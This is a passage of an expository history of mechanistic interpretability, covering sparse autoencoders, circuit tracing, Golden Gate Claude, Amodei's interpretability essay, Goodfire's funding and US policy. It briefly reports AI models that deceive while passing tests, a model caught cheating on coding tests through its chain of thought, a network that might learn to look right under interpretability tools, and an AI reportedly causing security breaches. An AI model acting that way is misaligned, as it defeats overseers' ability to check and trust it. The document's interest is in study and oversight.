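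Many language researchers adopted the name anyway. Saphra and Wiegreffe give a half-joking explanation: students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and student societies have free pizza. When Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech asked people who had not yet started a PhD what excited them most, they overwhelmingly answered mechanistic interpretability. A researcher who had studied the insides of language models for years could attract those students by using the name. Nanda welcomed this as a sign that the field was growing beyond the effective altruism movement, where many of its early members came from.

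### Workshops and journals

The first academic workshop with "mechanistic interpretability" in its name at a main machine learning conference took place at ICML in Vienna on July 27, 2024. Nanda, one of the organisers, called it "a lagging indicator" of the field's legitimacy in *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024). The workshop received more than 140 submissions, according to NeurIPS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2025), and its own site lists 93 accepted papers (ICML, 2024), so at most about two-thirds were accepted. Reviewers did not know who had written each paper, but acceptance was easier than at the main conference. The papers did not count as formal publications, so their authors could still submit them elsewhere.

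The organisers, who came from universities as well as Google DeepMind, acknowledged on the site that industry and academia used different notation and terminology. They invited Saphra to join the panel. Wiegreffe helped organise the next workshop, at NeurIPS in San Diego in December 2025. Olah and Been Kim, a co-author of the study on editing facts, gave keynote talks there. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) invited papers for a third workshop, in Seoul in July 2026, which Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned around a debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches.

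About as many people attended the 2025 workshop as had signed up for BlackboxNLP in 2018. The comparison is rough, because not everyone who signs up attends and the two conferences differ in size, but it suggests that academic interest in how language models work internally was already substantial before the circuits group began studying them.

There are signs of a gradual merger at other venues. BlackboxNLP (2025) included a competition to locate circuits, in which each entry had to cover at least two models and two tasks. The first of that year's 28 full papers listed in BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* is about testing sparse autoencoders. Universities in New England started their own series of meetings with NEMI (2024), whose speakers included Max Tegmark of MIT and Martin Wattenberg of Harvard. The second meeting, NEMI (2025), took place that August and particularly encouraged graduate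 students from the region to submit work. Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues brought the subject back to image recognition, where it had begun, with *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, a workshop at the computer vision conference CVPR. The subject reached research on search engines in 2026, although ECIR's *Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found only a few existing studies to discuss.

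The first surveys in journals came from natural language processing. In 2022, *Computational Linguistics* published Belinkov's review of probes, and *Transactions of the ACL* published a survey of research on individual neurons. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published Bereska and Gavves's review of mechanistic interpretability in 2024 and a long list of the field's open problems in 2025.

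### Publishing without reviewers

Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most research from the mechanistic interpretability community appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some members argued against publishing at all because they feared their results would help others build dangerous AI. Many language researchers didn't know the community existed, and its members may have assumed that these researchers were absent from the forums because they weren't interested.

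The main harm was probably duplicated work. An NLP reviewer could have pointed an author to earlier papers, or asked whether a probe also succeeded on a random network. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that newer tools, including sparse autoencoders, have many of the weaknesses that NLP researchers had already found in probes. People who had not read that literature had to rediscover the problems.

In return, researchers could share unfinished ideas quickly and write for readers who did not know academic conventions. Formal publication took extra work. In 2023 Nanda described putting considerable effort into rewriting the grokking study for a peer-reviewed venue, in the hope of interesting academics. The NLP conferences had also discouraged submissions by restricting when researchers could post preprints, a rule the ACL has since dropped. Even after mechanistic researchers began submitting to general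 machine learning conferences, they largely stayed away from the specialist NLP venues, as Nanda conceded at a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023.

Peer review would not have solved every problem. The causal tracing paper appeared at NeurIPS, one of the most selective conferences in machine learning, and readers still concluded that tracing shows where to edit a model. Hase and colleagues cast doubt on that conclusion by running the experiment for each fact separately, which they could do because Meng and colleagues had released their code and data.

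## Company teams and sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2025

At the start of 2023, researchers still could not explain most of the neurons in a language model. OpenAI tried using GPT-4 to describe neurons one at a time, with poor results. Anthropic trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's activations in terms of features that are easier to describe than neurons. By August 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had trained large sparse autoencoders of their own.

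### GPT-4 describes 307,200 neurons

Nick Cammarata, who had spent months on ten curve detectors, had the idea of giving such work to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied it to every neuron in GPT-2 XL. The method had three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a few short excerpts that strongly activate a neuron, along with the activation at each token, and writes a brief description of what the neuron responds to.
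2. GPT-4 then receives only the description and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token of other excerpts.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that the description does not help to predict them.

The average score was only 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI said most of those neurons were not very interesting. Descriptions written by people scored higher than GPT-4's, but still poorly. Scores were also lower in later layers and in larger models, a bad sign for a method that OpenAI eventually wanted to use on its largest models.

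Even a high score could mislead. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe a neuron that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that covered every "stop" also scored well. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether neurons activate on all the texts that fit their description and on no others, and found that even the most confident descriptions were often wrong. The score also doesn't measure how a neuron affects the model's output. Bills and colleagues had a stricter test that inserts the predicted activations into the model and measures how much its output changes, but it took too much compute to use widely.

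MIT researchers made the process more like an experiment with MAIA, a system that lets a model generate and edit images, see how a neuron responds and revise its hypothesis. But Atkinson and Feucht (2024) concluded in *Automated Interpretability*, notes for a university course, that the hard problems were mainly conceptual, because nobody knew which units to interpret.

Another OpenAI experiment supports this view. Leo Gao started with random mixtures of neurons, then alternated several times between having GPT-4 describe each mixture and adjusting the mixture to fit its description better. In one layer, the resulting mixtures averaged a score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The procedure selects for high scores, so this comparison favors the mixtures. Still, it suggests that the low scores were due as much to the neurons as to GPT-4's descriptions.

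### How a sparse autoencoder works

Anthropic first tried to train models without superposition. The team forced models to use very few neurons at a time, in some cases only one, but the neurons still had several meanings. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why, using a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose there are four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron detects one context, the model is right in that context but has to guess among three words in the others, so its average error is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron detects two contexts, the model always has to guess between two words, but its average error is lower, at ln 2 or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

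The team then left the model as it was and looked for the features in its activations. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps. The encoder turns the model's activations, x, into a much longer list of feature activations:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, and the weights wᵢ and the constant bᵢ determine when the feature is active. The decoder then rebuilds the original activations by adding up the features' directions, dᵢ, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant c:

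x′ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = |x − x′|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is a penalty on active features. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy its input using hundreds of meaningless features at once. The penalty includes |dᵢ|, the length of each direction, because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce it by making the activations tiny and the directions very long. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this version.

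For example, take a layer that outputs two numbers and an autoencoder with three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). These directions are 120 degrees apart and have length 1. Suppose the activations are (2, 0) and λ is 0.2. The table compares four possible answers.

| Feature activations | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
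| 3, 1, 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.9, 0, 0 | (1.9, 0) | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The second and third answers both reproduce the activations perfectly, but the third uses one feature instead of three and has a lower loss. An encoder can produce the third answer by using the directions as its weights and −0.1 as each constant. This gives 1.9, −1.1 and −1.1 before the encoder sets negative values to zero, so only the first feature remains active.

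The last row has the lowest loss even though its reconstruction is slightly wrong, because the penalty pushes the autoencoder to underestimate how active a feature is. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later removed this flaw.

Unlike with a probe, nobody chooses the features in advance. People or other models name each feature afterwards, based on what activates it.

### Thousands of features in 512 neurons

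Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a language model with one layer of attention heads and one layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders of several sizes on eight billion sets of activations and focused on one with 4,096 features. At about the same time, the independent researchers Huben, Cunningham and colleagues reached similar results, which they published in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024).

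One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature and 98% of those that activate it strongly. No single neuron matches the feature, and the one with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of languages other than English. When the researchers fixed the feature at its highest value, the model began to write Arabic script after a list of numbers. They also trained a second model from a different random start, and its autoencoder contained a feature that was active in almost the same places, with a correlation of 0.91. This is evidence for universality, though only between two models with the same design and training data.

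The team had picked this feature because Arabic script is easy for a program to recognise. To judge more typical features, Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at weak as well as strong activations, because many neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at their strongest activations. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, while 0 meant that Jermyn could not even guess what a neuron represented. He was the only rater, but an automated test also favoured features. Following OpenAI's method, Anthropic's Claude described each feature or neuron and then used the description to predict its activations, and its predictions were better for features than for neurons.

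The team also tested whether an autoencoder would produce interpretable features from any model. They shuffled the model's weights and trained a new autoencoder on the resulting activations. Many of its features responded to a single word, and the team could not make much sense of the others. Saliency maps had failed a similar test in 2018.

The number of features in the model was less clear. In larger autoencoders, one feature often split into several narrower ones. One of these autoencoders had over a hundred features that mainly responded to "the" in different contexts. An autoencoder's size therefore partly determines what counts as a feature.

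### Millions of features in Claude

Because a one-layer model can barely write, it was unclear whether the method would work on models people use. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token.

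Many of these features were far more abstract than Arabic script. One responds to errors in computer code, including misspelled variable names in three programming languages and division by zero, but not to a spelling mistake in an English sentence. When the researchers set it to a high value, the model reported an error in correct code. When they set it to a strongly negative value, the model gave the output that faulty code would have produced without its error. The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Setting it to ten times its usual maximum made the model describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic showed this effect to the public as Golden Gate Claude.

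These interventions are better evidence than the names, because their effects matched interpretations based only on what activated the features. They do not show that a feature means only what its name suggests. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate about a thousand activating examples for each of several features. It rated strong activations as fitting the names closely and weak ones less well. The researchers argued that strong activations matter most because they affect the output most. This is reasonable, but anyone using the feature to detect text about the bridge would still get many false positives unless they ignored weak activations.

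The set of features was also incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even with the largest autoencoder. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The team estimated that finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would require roughly a billion working features. The largest autoencoder had about 12 million. The rest of its features, about 65%, were "dead", meaning that they never activated in ten million tokens.

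### OpenAI and Google DeepMind build their own

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the autoencoder's penalty on feature activity with an encoder that keeps a fixed number of the largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error, so training no longer pushes the autoencoder to understate feature activations. They trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. They also found ways to keep features in use, so that only 7% were dead, compared with up to 90% in their experiments without these changes.

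OpenAI judged its features in more ways than Anthropic had. Gao and colleagues prepared 61 tasks with known answers, such as telling languages apart, and checked whether a single feature could do each one. They also tested whether simple patterns of words could predict when a feature is active without also matching text where it is inactive, which was the weakness of the "stop" description. Larger autoencoders generally did better, but larger language models needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error.

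In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 autoencoders, with over 30 million features in total, on Google's Gemma 2 models. They covered every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Anthropic and OpenAI had mostly studied a single point in a large model, which is not enough to follow a computation from one layer to the next. In Google's design, each feature has its own threshold and stays at zero below it. The training penalty depends on how many features are active, not on how strongly they activate. Human raters found features from this design about as interpretable as those from OpenAI's design and one other.

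The project used more than 20% as much computing as training GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 million gigabytes) of activations.

### What the reconstructions lose

An autoencoder never reproduces a model's activations perfectly, and the missing part may contain something important. The four projects measured this loss differently.

| Project | Model | Features | What the reconstruction keeps |
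|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer model | 4,096 | 79% of what the layer of neurons contributes to prediction |
| Bricken and colleagues, largest run | One-layer model | 131,072 | 94.5% of the same |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Up to 34 million | At least 65% of the variation in activations |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | Predictions as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing |
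| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 | Over 30 million in total | Varies by autoencoder, with larger losses in the residual stream than in single layers |

Estimates of how much of a model's performance a sparse autoencoder preserves depend heavily on the measure. Bricken and colleagues compared how much predictions worsen when a layer's activations are replaced by the reconstruction with how much they worsen when the activations are deleted. By this measure, OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4 preserves 98.2% of the layer's contribution. But deleting the residual stream ruins a model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues therefore also used training compute as a measure, and found that GPT-4 with the reconstructed activations predicts only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Studying only the features therefore means, in effect, studying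 a much weaker model, which may lack the abilities that interest safety researchers.

Measures of reconstruction do not show whether a sparse autoencoder has found the right features. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that researchers had not agreed on a reliable way to judge sparse autoencoders. A stricter test would replace every feature activation with a prediction based on the feature's written description, but Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that this would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 for 100,000 features on a single passage of 4,096 tokens.

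### Tracing how Claude answers a question

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active but not how they produce an answer. Anthropic addressed this in two papers published together in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for tracing that process, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

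The team first trained a network of replacement features. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses only a few features at a time, but it learns to reproduce what the model's layers of neurons compute from their input, rather than copy activations at one point. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the neurons' output at that layer and every later one. For Haiku, the team trained 30 million features.

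Replacing the neurons with these features gives a model that is easier to study but doesn't fully match the original. In a test on an 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original in half of the cases. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones.

For any one prompt, the researchers then add back whatever the replacement got wrong, as "error" terms that nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention heads to look where they looked in the original model. The output now matches the original exactly, and each feature's effect on a later one is a simple product:

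influence of feature A on feature B = activation of A × weight from A to B

Olah's group had used nearly the same formula as an approximation in 2018. Here the design makes the formula exact for direct links between features, but only within the replacement model.

The result is a graph whose points represent tokens, features, errors and possible outputs, and whose arrows represent influences. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes those that matter least. This typically cuts the number of points by a factor of ten while losing only 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of points remain, and researchers group those with similar meanings by hand.

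In one example, Haiku had to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model seems both to work out that Dallas is in Texas, whose capital is Austin, and to use a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that prompt the model to name a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together raise the score of "Austin". There is also a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

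The researchers checked this in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain these results.

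Using the method, the team also found planning in about half of the poems it studied. When Haiku continued a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line, and changing them changed how the line ended.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. "Satisfying" is their own judgement, so a sceptic might put the share lower. Even in the published examples, which they described as success cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graphs also didn't explain why the attention heads attended to particular tokens, only what information they moved. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added an explanation of this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

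### The three teams

Anthropic's team dated from the company's founding in 2021 and had the most continuity. Olah was a senior author throughout, and Shan Carter, his Distill co-founder, worked with him again. *Towards Monosemanticity* had five core contributors, *Scaling Monosemanticity* had 26 authors, and *Circuit Tracing* had 27. Anthropic quickly hired people who had started outside it. By May 2024 they included Hoagy Cunningham, from the independent group that had published on sparse autoencoders; Callum McDougall, who had founded ARENA; and Monte MacDiarmid, whom Open Philanthropy had once listed as a grant recipient.

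At OpenAI, a new group took up interpretability after most of the original Clarity team had left or moved to other work. William Saunders and Jeff Wu led the 2023 study of neurons, which had ten authors, including Cammarata and Gabriel Goh from the Circuits thread. The 2024 study of GPT-4 came from OpenAI's Superalignment Interpretability team and had nine authors, six of whom had worked on the earlier paper. OpenAI's team was less stable than Anthropic's, and by December 2024 Atkinson and Feucht were calling the team behind the neuron study "departed but not forgotten".

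Neel Nanda, who was about to join DeepMind in early 2023, went on to lead its mechanistic interpretability team. *Gemma Scope* had ten authors, including Nanda, who led coordination of its launch and, with Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, led and advised the project. Tom Lieberum, who had worked on the grokking study as an independent researcher, led the evaluations and the writing. Senthooran Rajamanoharan developed the autoencoder design and led the training. Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the indirect object study, handled early access and the release.

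Author lists suggest that each company had about ten to thirty people contributing to this research at a time. The lists are only a rough guide to team size, because they include executives such as Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist in 2023, and people who mainly worked on something else.

### What outsiders could use

In 2023, OpenAI released its descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons, along with the code. In 2024 it published the code for its autoencoders, a complete set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, and a website for browsing the features of its GPT-4 autoencoder. Anthropic also let readers browse features, but it kept Claude's weights secret for reasons of safety and competition, so outsiders could look at a feature that represented code errors but could not set it to a high value to see its effect on the model.

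*Gemma Scope* made such experiments possible on a fairly modern model. Google had already released the weights of Gemma 2, and it published the autoencoders under a licence that lets anyone use and adapt them. University groups could download autoencoders they could never have afforded to train. The autoencoders also worked almost as well on the version of Gemma 2 trained to follow instructions, so researchers did not have to train new ones for it. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosted an interactive demonstration.

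In 2025, Google released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders, which provide the kind of replacement features that circuit tracing needs. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) is one of the studies that use Gemma Scope 2.

Circuit tracing became available to outsiders within two months, when Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that draws the graphs for popular models with public weights. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the work with Decode Research, and Neuronpedia hosted the graphs. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Decode, the non-profit EleutherAI and the start-up Goodfire then reproduced and extended the method, and Neuronpedia published their results.

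These releases let outsiders test the methods, but not most of the claims about commercial models. A researcher can check whether Gemma gets from Dallas to Austin in two steps, but only Anthropic can repeat the experiment on Claude's internal features. The releases also steered people towards the companies' approach, because studying a sparse autoencoder had become much easier than inventing an alternative. Lieberum and colleagues themselves still described the technique as immature, and asked users to find out whether the features were the model's true concepts and whether they helped with real tasks when compared with fair baselines.

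## Public attention, start-up money and government notice, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its study of the features inside Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. Two days later it let the public try a version of the chatbot in which one of those features was always strongly active. Over the next two years, venture capitalists invested in mechanistic interpretability, the White House included a paragraph about it in a plan, and it appeared on a well-known list of new technologies.

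### Golden Gate Claude

The feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and is inactive on most text. To hold its activation, f, at a high value, v, a program shifts the model's activations, x, along the feature's direction, d, at every token:

x → x + (v − f)d

If someone asks for a pasta recipe, f is zero, so the program adds the full vd. The later layers then receive activations that represent the bridge more strongly than they would for any ordinary text.

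According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, this version of the chatbot suggested spending $10 on the bridge's toll and wrote a love story about a car eager to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, posted a recipe from the chatbot in which the cook wipes the fog off the bridge and pours warm chocolate over it.

For 24 hours, anyone using Claude's website could open Golden Gate Claude by clicking on a logo. Anthropic wanted people to see what interpretability research could do. It stressed that it had not given the model a hidden instruction to pretend to be the Golden Gate Bridge, or retrained it on new examples.

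Visitors had to take it on trust that the feature caused the behaviour, because a hidden instruction could have produced much the same replies. The evidence for this was in the research paper. But the demonstration also showed that the effect held up under questions the public chose, not only in the examples the researchers had picked for their paper.

Anthropic called the change "precise" and "surgical", which fairly describes what the team did to the activations. The effect on the chatbot was much less precise, because it brought up the bridge in answer to most questions, even when it was irrelevant. Suppressing deception for safety is harder, because a developer has to change one kind of behaviour and leave the rest of the model as useful as before. Anthropic pointed out that the same technique can strengthen or weaken features related to deception, criminal activity and dangerous code,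 but presented safer models as something further research might achieve.

### Amodei's 2027 target

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that many risks of AI are hard to address because nobody can see how the models work. His main example was deception. A model that deceives people may also behave well in tests, so he compared testing for deception to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, along with many other faults. Developers could scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, as doctors do before and after treatment.

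Amodei also listed more ordinary benefits. Developers might be able to block every trick that gets a model to reveal dangerous information, instead of discovering them one by one. Lenders can't use opaque models to assess mortgages where the law requires them to explain their decisions. Models that predict the properties of DNA and proteins have learned patterns that biologists would like to understand.

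Amodei's case for urgency depended on two forecasts. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, but he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore set a goal that by 2027 interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems". This goal was much more ambitious than his own forecast, and because he didn't define "reliably" or "most", it will be hard to agree on whether the company has met it. By his account, Anthropic had found about 30 million features in a medium-sized model, while even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean it had found about 3% of them at best.

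Amodei asked other AI companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to put more resources into interpretability. He warned them that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers pay for explanations. He also encouraged academics, particularly neuroscientists, to join the field.

He wanted governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed making the tests compulsory, because the methods were so immature that it was unclear what a law should require. He also wanted stricter control of chip exports to China. He argued that a lead of one or two years would let democratic countries spend some of that time on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. This only works if companies in the leading country are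 willing to slow down, and competition among them gives them a reason not to.

Amodei's essay served Anthropic's interests. In it he advertised jobs on the company's interpretability team and proposed a disclosure rule that would have been a small burden on Anthropic, which already published a safety policy. But he also conceded a gap between the theory and its practical value, which a company would not do if it only wanted to sell the research.

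### Goodfire raises $207 million

Amodei mentioned in the essay that Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups. One was Goodfire, a San Francisco company whose chief scientist, Tom McGrath, had led a research team at Google DeepMind. Amodei thanked McGrath, among others, for comments on drafts.

| Date | Round | Sum | Lead investor | Other investors include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Seed | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Juniper Ventures |
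| April 2025 | Series A | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Lightspeed, Anthropic, B Capital |
| February 2026 | Series B | $150 million | B Capital | Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed, Salesforce Ventures, Eric Schmidt |

Goodfire's first product idea was a set of tools for finding faults in AI models (Deng, 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*). Lightspeed expected governments to require explainable AI and businesses to need clear reasons for what their models do.

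Goodfire raised its second round less than a year after it was founded. In the company's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. Part of the money was for Ember, a platform that gives customers access to the features inside a model. The law firm Pillsbury (2025), which advised Goodfire, published its notice of the deal on April 22, and Amodei's essay came out the same month.

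The third round valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion, according to the company's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Goodfire did not name Anthropic as an investor this time. Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026) lists Schmidt as a new backer. Schmidt was an early investor in Anthropic and has a foundation that funds research on detecting deception.

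By then Goodfire was using interpretability for more than finding faults. It had used it during training to halve how often a language model made things up, and had identified a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by studying a biological model built by the company Prima Mente. Goodfire now wanted to help customers design models intentionally, as Chris Olah had long hoped engineers would. Its approach also carried a risk Olah had noticed in 2018, that a network may learn only to appear right when examined with interpretability tools.

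Goodfire's three rounds total $207 million in 18 months. Open Philanthropy's interpretability grants from 2022 to 2024 came to an estimated $8 million, excluding anything Redwood Research spent on the subject. The comparison is rough because a start-up also has to pay for sales, customer support and product development, but even a tenth of Goodfire's money would be more than twice the grants.

OpenAI also became interested in Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. The headline's $5 billion-plus price is at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability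 Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had moved from OpenAI to Goodfire.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI had recently considered buying Goodfire and competes with one of Goodfire's investors. OpenAI's protocols sensibly include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but disclosure doesn't remove Goodfire's conflicts of interest.

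### The AI Action Plan

The White House (2025) published *America's AI Action Plan* in July, with a section headed "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". In it, the administration wrote that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that developers often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output. It argued that a system is hard to use in defence, or anywhere else that lives are at stake, if nobody can predict what it will do.

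The plan contained three recommendations on the subject:

- DARPA should launch a technology programme on interpretability, control and robustness with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the Commerce Department.
- The government should give these subjects priority in its next strategic plan for AI research.
- Several departments and academic partners should organise a hackathon in which people from American universities test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security flaws.

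Breaking Defense pointed out that the plan was not an executive order and only recommended actions. The part on interpretability set no budget and did not require companies to explain their models or disclose how they examine them. It included neither Amodei's disclosure rule nor the kind of regulation that Lightspeed had expected. It also referred to interpretability in general, which includes much more than circuits and features.

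Researchers had lobbied for interpretability. *AI Action Plan RFI*, a joint reply to the government's consultation by Bau, McGrath, Schwettmann and an MIT colleague, described work at universities and at Goodfire. MacKenzie wrote in *White House Releases AI Action Plan* that the plan included several ideas proposed by the advocacy group ARI, among them research on interpretability and control. Such groups have an incentive to take credit, and the administration may have had its own reasons for including those ideas. AEI's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) still listed interpretability among the gaps that might need more federal involvement, quoting an Anthropic blog post to make the case.

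DARPA and NSF acted on the first recommendation by announcing the AI Forge programme on June 1, 2026. In its report on the programme, DARPA quotes the sentence from the plan as its mandate. The report also drew on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and government AI officials, so the companies helped shape the questions that universities would study. Griffin (2026), in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, counted 15 research challenges in the report. NSF wanted "operational interpretability", meaning explanations that go beyond routine settings. The next steps were a call for abstracts and a pitch day, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*.

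Congress passed binding rules on AI in the defence act for fiscal year 2026 (Public Law 119-60). LawAI, a legal research organisation, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions. The most notable require the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI and to develop a standard way of assessing the models it uses. Such an assessment could include examining a model's internals, but neither provision is specifically about interpretability.

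### A breakthrough technology

MIT Technology Review included mechanistic interpretability in its annual list of ten breakthrough technologies for 2026, published in the January/February issue. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven wrote the entry, which appeared online on January 12.

The magazine reasoned that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every day, but even the companies that build them don't know exactly how they work. This makes it hard to understand the models' limits, find out why they make things up or set effective guardrails. The magazine also judged that in 2025 researchers at top AI companies had given the public "the best sense yet" of what happens inside language models, according to a copy of the entry, Infotechzy's *Mechanistic interpretability* (2026).

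Knowledge Atlas' *MIT Technology Review*, a set of notes on the entry, lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the website Neuronpedia as key players. It also mentions that some researchers think language models are too complicated for anyone ever to understand fully. The magazine responded that several tools together could reveal more and more.

One of those tools was reading a model's chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. OpenAI had used it to catch a model cheating on coding tests. The method is not mechanistic in the narrow sense, because it needs no knowledge of features or circuits. The magazine was therefore recognising a wider effort to find out what models are doing, and its choice is weaker evidence for circuits research than the entry's title suggests. In October the magazine returned to the subject with a report on an essay by Cammarata,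 which Newsroom America noted had drawn both praise and scepticism.

### Did publicity speed adoption?

Much of the field's growth was under way before the public heard about it. When Golden Gate Claude appeared in May 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team was three years old and Open Philanthropy had been making grants for two years. Between May and August, OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced large sparse autoencoders, NSF awarded a grant for a shared laboratory, and the field held its first workshop at a major machine learning conference, but each of these must have taken months to prepare. Newcomers were already interested too, since about half the final presentations at MATS the previous winter had featured interpretability.

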